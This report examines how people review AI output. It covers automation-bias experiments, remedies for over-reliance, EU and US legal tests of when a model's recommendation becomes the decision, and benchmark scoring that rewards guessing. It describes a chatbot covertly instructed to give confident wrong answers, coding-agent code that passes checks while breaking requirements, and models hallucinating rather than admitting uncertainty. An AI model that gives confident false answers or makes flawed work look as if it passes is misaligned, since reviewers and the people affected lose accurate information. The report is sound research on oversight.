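Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a confident explanation.

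In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

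A reviewer with those rates is a poor checker. If a model were right 90% of the time, and the reviewer accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the error rate among accepted answers would be 8.7%, down only slightly from 10% before the check.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". The term may be too strong, because many participants would probably have chosen the tempting answer without any help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80%. The chatbot also helped more than it hurt if its right and wrong answers were equally common, since people with access to it then solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those without.

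Expertise does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

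Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the partly flawed advice was worse than none.

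Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result and missed the other 43 (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

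In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of these they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this defect, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that exposed a defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

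### How often people say they check

Outside the laboratory, people choose which answers to check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter described deciding based on what was at stake, verifying an answer for a university essay but not one about an everyday fact.

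Deciding whether to check an answer based on the stakes is sensible, but some participants also went by whether the answer seemed odd. One checked "only" when answers "seem wrong or unclear to me". People who check this way catch clumsy mistakes but miss those that are fluently written. The 38% figure is also probably too high, because some participants who said they always verified also admitted relying on summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it.

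Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 chat log exchanges in which a user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The logs don't record whether people looked anything up elsewhere, so the true share of checked answers could be higher. But the figure also includes users who just asked "Are you sure?", which sends the question back to the model that made the claim.

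### What makes errors harder to catch

Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. People who look for something uncommon, such as abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones, answer "no" more readily and miss more of what they are looking for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this as the prevalence effect. If this effect applies to reviewing a model's work, a better model will make fewer errors, but reviewers will miss a larger share of them. The three experiments with planted errors probably understate the share that reviewers miss, because errors in them were common. About half of the chatbot's puzzle answers, half of the recommendations in the flawed medical set and two-thirds of the coding agent's programs were wrong.

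Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is only suggestive.

Fluent writing removes a clue that readers would otherwise use to spot errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people take unhedged statements as confident, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones whether or not they are correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If a newer model makes the same factual mistake but explains it consistently,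 readers have fewer signs that the answer is wrong.

A reviewer with independent knowledge depends less on such clues. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists showed the same pattern with a simulated AI that was not a language model. They first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to establish trust, and then forty more, twelve of which had wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers went from 82% to 46%, so even they followed many suggestions that they would have recognised as wrong on their own.

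People need time as well as knowledge to check an answer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than participants without time pressure.

Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8, though some of the extra time went to the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, one person could handle about 44 such tasks in an eight-hour day. If a company's agents produced 200 a day, that person would have 2.4 minutes for each. They could still click "approve" on all of them, and the company's records would look the same as if each had been reviewed carefully.

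### Testing the remedies

An old remedy is to have people form their own answer before they see the model's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers other ways of making people stop and think. Biswas and Lin, citing earlier experiments with AI advice, write that it may reduce over-reliance but takes effort. It works best for people who can do the task themselves. A physician whose own diagnosis differs from the model's has a reason to look again. But people working alone on Shaw and Nave's puzzles were wrong more than half of the time, so if they had disagreed with the chatbot, they would have had little basis for deciding which answer to trust. Doing the task first also takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

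Highlighting doubtful passages takes less effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and a model's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score, by reasoning step, or by shading individual words.

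None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty for each step made people less likely to open links or search, perhaps because the display felt like a check in itself. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an older model that was often confident when wrong, so a better measure of uncertainty might help more. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes one, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted passages. Methods that look for inconsistencies between answers to the same question also miss errors that appear in every answer.

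Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with ratings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, and the light would be green for a mistake that all three models shared.

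Training in AI did not prevent the errors in the 2025 physician trial, and without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the training reduced them. Immediate feedback looks more promising. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, however, and the experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

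Feedback may also explain why research on explanations has had such mixed results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when participants received explanations and learned how their decisions turned out, but worse when they received explanations without that feedback. In ordinary use, people often don't find out that an answer was wrong, or find out only months later.

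A second human reader, like a second model, adds little if both tend to miss the same errors, and some defects are hard for everyone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' hardest task, participants fixed only 8% of the defects. Even two reviewers working separately on that task would both miss a defect about 85% of the time, compared with about 6% in the easiest task, where participants fixed 75%. A second reader is most useful for errors the first would probably catch anyway, unless the second knows something the first does not. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* adds that people who work under the same conditions, with the same rarity of errors, can develop the same bias.

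### When a person and a model do better together

People can improve results even when they are poor at detecting errors. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. With AI help, they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which they can't have done by copying its answers.

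The broader evidence is less favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These averages cover very different tasks, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. But their conventional 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

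How well a person and an AI do together seems to depend most on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 review, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 7% of the chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, when they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one about three-quarters of the time. At these rates, review would raise accuracy to about 54% for a model that is right half of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, review would lower accuracy to about 85%, because there would be many more right answers to reject by mistake. People would probably reject fewer answers from a model they knew to be that accurate, but they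 would then catch fewer errors too.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar result from a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access gained little from a model that did better on its own, so relying too little on a model can do as much harm as relying on it too much.

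Written cases may also exaggerate how readily physicians defer in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught, because the researchers did not plant any.

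Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it suggests giving reviewers the parts of an output that a person can judge better than the model. For example, an AI scribe may record a physical examination that never happened, and the clinician who reads the note knows whether one took place.

### When human review is a real check

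Reviewers need to be able to recognise a wrong answer without the model's help. In the programming experiment, skill in Python was associated with catching defects, but experience with AI agents was not. Companies that have their most junior staff review AI output, because reviewing looks easier than writing, are therefore relying on the people least likely to find the errors.

Reviewers also need enough time for the number of outputs they receive, and a company can calculate how much before it installs the system. If a careful review takes ten minutes and the schedule allows two, reviewers will not check most outputs carefully.

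Reviewers also need access to evidence, because without it they can judge only whether an output sounds right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Many chatbot answers leave the reader to find the evidence. Of the recorded answers that Biswas and Lin examined, 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. To check an output, a clinician needs the recording or transcript of the consultation, and a programmer needs the full requirements and a way to run new tests.

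Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject the output. Participants in the experiments could overrule the AI without penalty. An employee who has to justify every rejection, or who falls behind a quota by sending work back, has a reason to let doubtful cases through. If the output takes effect before the review or regardless of the reviewer's decision, the false-accept rate is effectively 100%, though the reviewer may still get the blame for a mistake.

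Reviewers who have the competence, time, evidence and authority to check work properly may still not do so. Lawyers who filed briefs with invented cases, for example, could have looked the cases up. A reviewer's confidence is not a guide to whether the check was sound, as the programmers' ratings show. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors, as long as it removes any they miss before anyone acts on the work. Planting errors also makes mistakes more frequent, which may keep reviewers more alert to real ones.

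## When a tool has become the decision-maker

An organisation can describe a model as a tool, have an employee approve every output, and still leave the decisions to the model. Courts and regulators have developed several tests for when a recommendation amounts to a decision.

### Product features that lead to authority use

Some products leave more room for checking than others. A page of ten search results lets the reader choose between sources, but if the page opens with one written answer, the software has already chosen. Similarly, if software shows an official only the 20 applications it ranks most urgent out of 500, the official can reorder those 20 but will never see an urgent one ranked 480th.

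When a tool gives a confident answer without evidence, readers get no hint that it may be wrong and have nothing to check it against. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the EU's AI law, says human oversight fails when the tool presents a settled answer with no sign of uncertainty, or when reviewers can override it only by escalating the case. Showing uncertainty may not be enough, since none of the displays in the experiment with medical questions made people more accurate.

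Other products act unless someone stops them. If a refusal letter goes out by default after 24 hours, a reviewer who is off sick has in effect approved it. Volume alone can also rule out a real review. At 250 words a minute, an official would need 12 hours to read 300 decisions of 600 words each, before opening any supporting documents.

Applicants are often the last people who can catch a mistake, because they know their own income and address better than any official does. If the decision letter gives no reasons and the only contact is another chatbot, they can't use that knowledge to get a mistake corrected.

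These features make authority use more likely, but they don't prove it. An office could use a product with all of them and still check the results carefully by other means.

### An official who approves in seconds

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read applications for housing benefit. For each one, the model drafts a decision, an amount and a letter with reasons. Under the office's procedures, an official makes every decision by clicking "approve" or "return" on the draft. Each official receives 300 drafts a day, spends a median of eight seconds on each and approves 98% unchanged.

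The 98% approval rate doesn't show that the model is deciding, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of the drafts if 98% of them were right. The eight-second review time is better evidence, unless officials study the file before they open the draft.

The office could test how much the draft changes the outcome by taking closed cases, preparing one draft that grants the benefit and one that refuses it for each case, and giving the two versions to different officials. If officials grant a share *g* of the cases when given the draft that grants and a share *r* when given the draft that refuses, the effect of the draft is *g* − *r*. For officials who decided from the file alone, the difference would be about zero. If they granted 96% of the cases with one draft and 7% of the same cases with the other, the draft would be determining the outcome of nearly all of them. A small difference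 is no cause for concern, because a well-argued draft can legitimately sway an official in a borderline case.

### EU data protection law: how much the output influences the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having someone sign each decision. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long been a concern.

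The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ because of a poor score, and OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA argued that it had made no automated decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application.

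The court rejected this argument for two main reasons. First, it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. Second, the court was concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank might not have had it to give.

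The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference, because they followed the score in almost all cases. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* states that Article 22 then applies to the agency as well as the lender.

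The court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly". Whether a score is a decision depends on what the recipient does with it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another.

Article 22 still allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent OQ's case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so without an exception the organisation may not automate the decision, even if nobody objects.

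In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

Refusing housing benefit clearly has legal effects, so the benefits office's position depends on how much the official contributes. The reasoning in SCHUFA carries over fairly well, although it is not an exact precedent because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the office may run the model itself. If officials follow the draft in almost all cases without examining the file, the draft is the decision. EU data protection authorities had already written in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. If the draft is the decision, the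 office would probably need a national law that authorises automated decisions, since there is no contract and applicants who need the money can hardly refuse consent. It would also have to explain how the model reached a particular refusal, which is difficult with a language model. The model also wrote the reasons in the letter, and they may not be what led it to refuse.

### US medical device law: whether a clinician can review the basis

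In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which brings it under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress excluded some of this software in 2016. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out the law, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

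1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about an individual patient.

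The fourth condition is close to the distinction between tool use and authority use, but it concerns what the software makes possible, not what the clinician then does. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that to meet this condition, software should give the clinician the relevant patient information and indicate what is known and unknown. For example, a program that recommends a drug could show the guideline it used, the patient's kidney results and a note that a recent blood test is missing. The clinician could then see that the recommendation depends on the missing test.

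FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the exemption does not cover software for patients or their carers. A patient usually lacks the training to review a recommendation independently, even if the software shows the same evidence that a clinician would see.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. Cooley calls the changes incremental, but one affects whether a clinician can meaningfully review the software's output. National Law Review reports that when the FDA assesses the fourth condition, it now considers how time-critical the clinician's decision is and how far the software automates it. An alert that gives an emergency doctor one minute to respond could fail the condition even if all the evidence is on the screen. The agency also became more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation, and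 does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

The FDA does not regulate housing benefit, but its fourth condition is a useful test of the office's software. Officials who see only the finished letter cannot review its basis, but they could check the draft in a few minutes if the screen also showed the applicant's payslips, the income the model calculated from them and the rule it applied.

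Software with such a screen might pass even though officials approve each draft in eight seconds. Housing benefit decisions are not usually time-critical in the way emergency treatment is. The officials hurry because of their caseload, which the office sets and the developer may know nothing about.

### The EU AI Act: what the system is for

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it calls high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The Commission published these non-binding guidelines for consultation in May.

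According to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a developer can't take a benefits model off the list by requiring an official to approve each decision. In effect, the Commission avoids the question of whether the official really decides, which is hard to answer under Article 22.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, or performs a preparatory task. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or reliability. Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they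 have to document their reasons and register the system, and authorities can fine them for misclassifying it to avoid the rules.

The Commission interprets "preparatory" narrowly. The task has to come before the assessment and supply only general input, not a recommendation on the case. The draft gives several examples of software that helps officials handle benefits.

| What the system does | Status in the draft |
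|---|---|
| Translates an application | Exempt |
| Points the official to relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Exempt |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt |
| Answers legal questions about one applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a fraud investigation | High-risk |
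| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |

The office's model is clearly high-risk, since it differs from the last example only in the kind of benefit. It probably also profiles applicants, because it evaluates their finances. Splitting it into one module that extracts facts and another that drafts the letter would not make it less than high-risk, because the Commission assesses connected parts as a whole.

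The exemption for summaries is less convincing because it depends on the official reviewing the original reports, and an official who spends eight seconds on a case won't do that. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis, the official may refuse the benefit without learning of it. The Commission says that a developer can't obtain an exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement, but the exemption in this example rests largely on such a requirement.

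The office might also build its system on a general-purpose model whose terms of service prohibit such uses. The European Commission says that this prohibition is not enough if the developer's marketing or examples promote the use. DLA Piper (2026) warns that developers may find this standard hard to meet, since many advertise their models for recruitment, legal research and decisions in the public sector. An organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

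### The EU AI Act: what the overseer can do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor how it is working, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

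Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since errors in the model's advice lowered even trained physicians' scores in the 2025 trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Caseload is one such cause, and in the housing example the office controls it.

The office's officials could have all the powers in Article 14 but no time to use them. They can return a draft, and perhaps stop the system, but neither article sets a minimum review time. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee 300 decisions a day, or that an official with eight seconds per case lacks the necessary support. No court has decided this under the AI Act because the duties do not apply yet.

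The rules for the purposes listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, and some older systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

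Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for at least another year it will be the more important of the two EU laws for the benefits office.

### Comparing the tests

The table applies each test to the housing benefit model, using the FDA's condition only as an analogy.

| Test | What it depends on | Result for the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the output influences the decision | Probably an automated decision | Careful officials who agree with an accurate model can look like officials who check nothing |
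| FDA's fourth condition | Whether the user can review the basis for the output | Fails if officials see only the letter, but might pass if they see the evidence | Officials who have the evidence and don't look at it |
| AI Act Article 6 | The system's purpose and task | High-risk | Exempt summaries that nobody compares with the originals |
| AI Act Article 14 | What the overseer is able to do | Could pass on paper | Officials who have the power to reject a draft but no time to use it |

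The SCHUFA test is the closest to the distinction between tool use and authority use because it depends on what people do with the output. This also makes it the hardest test to apply in advance. Before release, a developer can find out whether its system recommends benefit decisions or shows its evidence, but not how officials in a particular office will use the output.

Changes in the office would also affect the result of each test differently. Suppose the office puts the evidence next to each draft and allows ten minutes per case. Officials would probably follow fewer wrong drafts, which would weaken the argument that the decisions are automated and bring the software closer to meeting the FDA's condition. The software would still be high-risk under the AI Act because its purpose would be the same. The change would be expensive, since an official could review only 42 cases in seven hours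 and the office would need about seven officials for every one it has now.

It would be cheaper to have the model summarise each application without recommending a decision. The developer could then probably claim an exemption under the AI Act, provided the summary did not evaluate the applicant. But if officials still decided in eight seconds, using only the summary, a family could still lose its benefit because the summary left out a dependent child. Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply, since the Court of Justice treated a step before the formal decision as a decision in SCHUFA.

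## What developers do to make outputs accurate, and what they disclaim

The officials in the housing benefit example can approve or return a draft, but they can't change how the model writes it. If an applicant's payslip is missing, the model might leave the income blank or fill in a plausible figure. The office can influence this with instructions, better documents or an extra check, but only the developer can change the training that makes the model more or less likely to guess.

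That training can also worsen a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

### Why tests reward guessing

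Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. Suppose a test asks two models for the birthdays of 1,000 people they have no information about. A model that guesses every time will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will rank above a model that always answers "I don't know", which will score zero.

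Developers use the later stages of training partly to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterwards because they are scored like students in an exam, who bluff when a blank answer earns nothing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They also looked at ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its grading guide, an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than no answer when search finds nothing useful.

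This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained under the usual scoring with one trained under different scoring. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and a developer chooses what to reward in its own training, whatever outside leaderboards measure. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered what it could from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

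### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The test's designer picks a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score from answering is

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

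For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. Some exams for people work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The net score in Artificial Analysis's recall test is the case *t* = 0.5, because a wrong answer cancels a right one. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers would score 43 points, and the hypothetical cautious model's 60 right and 2 wrong would score 54. But Fable might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated the larger penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in them. One well-calibrated model could then do best at every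 threshold. If the threshold is hidden, each model has to use a single level of caution, and which model does best depends on the penalty.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true chance is 60%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Penalties give developers a reason to make the model's confidence more accurate, but developers still need a method for doing so.

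The rule is also hard to apply to long answers. If an answer has ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 60%, so a model that applied the rule strictly would decline to answer. It could instead give only the five most useful claims, which have a 77% chance of all being right, enough to pass a threshold of 75%. Kalai and colleagues similarly describe the goal as the most useful response that meets the required confidence. They concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, and that a model can also hedge or ask a question.

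A penalty for mistakes suits some uses better than others. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding one to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but a programmer with a good test suite may prefer a model that always tries, because a failed attempt does little harm. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and users.

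### What declining to answer achieves and costs

An OpenAI summary of the same research compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions that Oumi later used to audit Google. Kalai and colleagues report how often each model was right, wrong or gave no specific answer. The last three rows of the table show what their formula gives for those results.

| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
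|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No specific answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would still rank it second, so a developer that reduces guessing can rank below one that doesn't.

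Even the newer model guessed too much. It got 26 of the 48 questions it answered wrong (54%), and under either penalty it would have scored higher by declining every question. The two models also differ in ways other than their willingness to abstain, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training a model to decline.

The newer model lost few right answers by withholding some here, because SimpleQA consists of questions that older models had got wrong, and most of the withheld answers would probably have been wrong too. On easier questions, the same caution would lead it to withhold more right answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a very low hallucination rate, but leaves roughly a third or more of Artificial Analysis's questions without a full answer. A person who gets no answer may check a reliable source or ask another chatbot that guesses.

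### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version, a model should indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

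Human agency matters most when someone asks for advice on an important decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. For the question about a tax-deductible expense, the model might point out which facts the answer depends on and leave the choice to the user. This protects the user from a model that takes over the decision, but not from basing the decision on a false statement, so they still depend on the model to be accurate or to admit its uncertainty.

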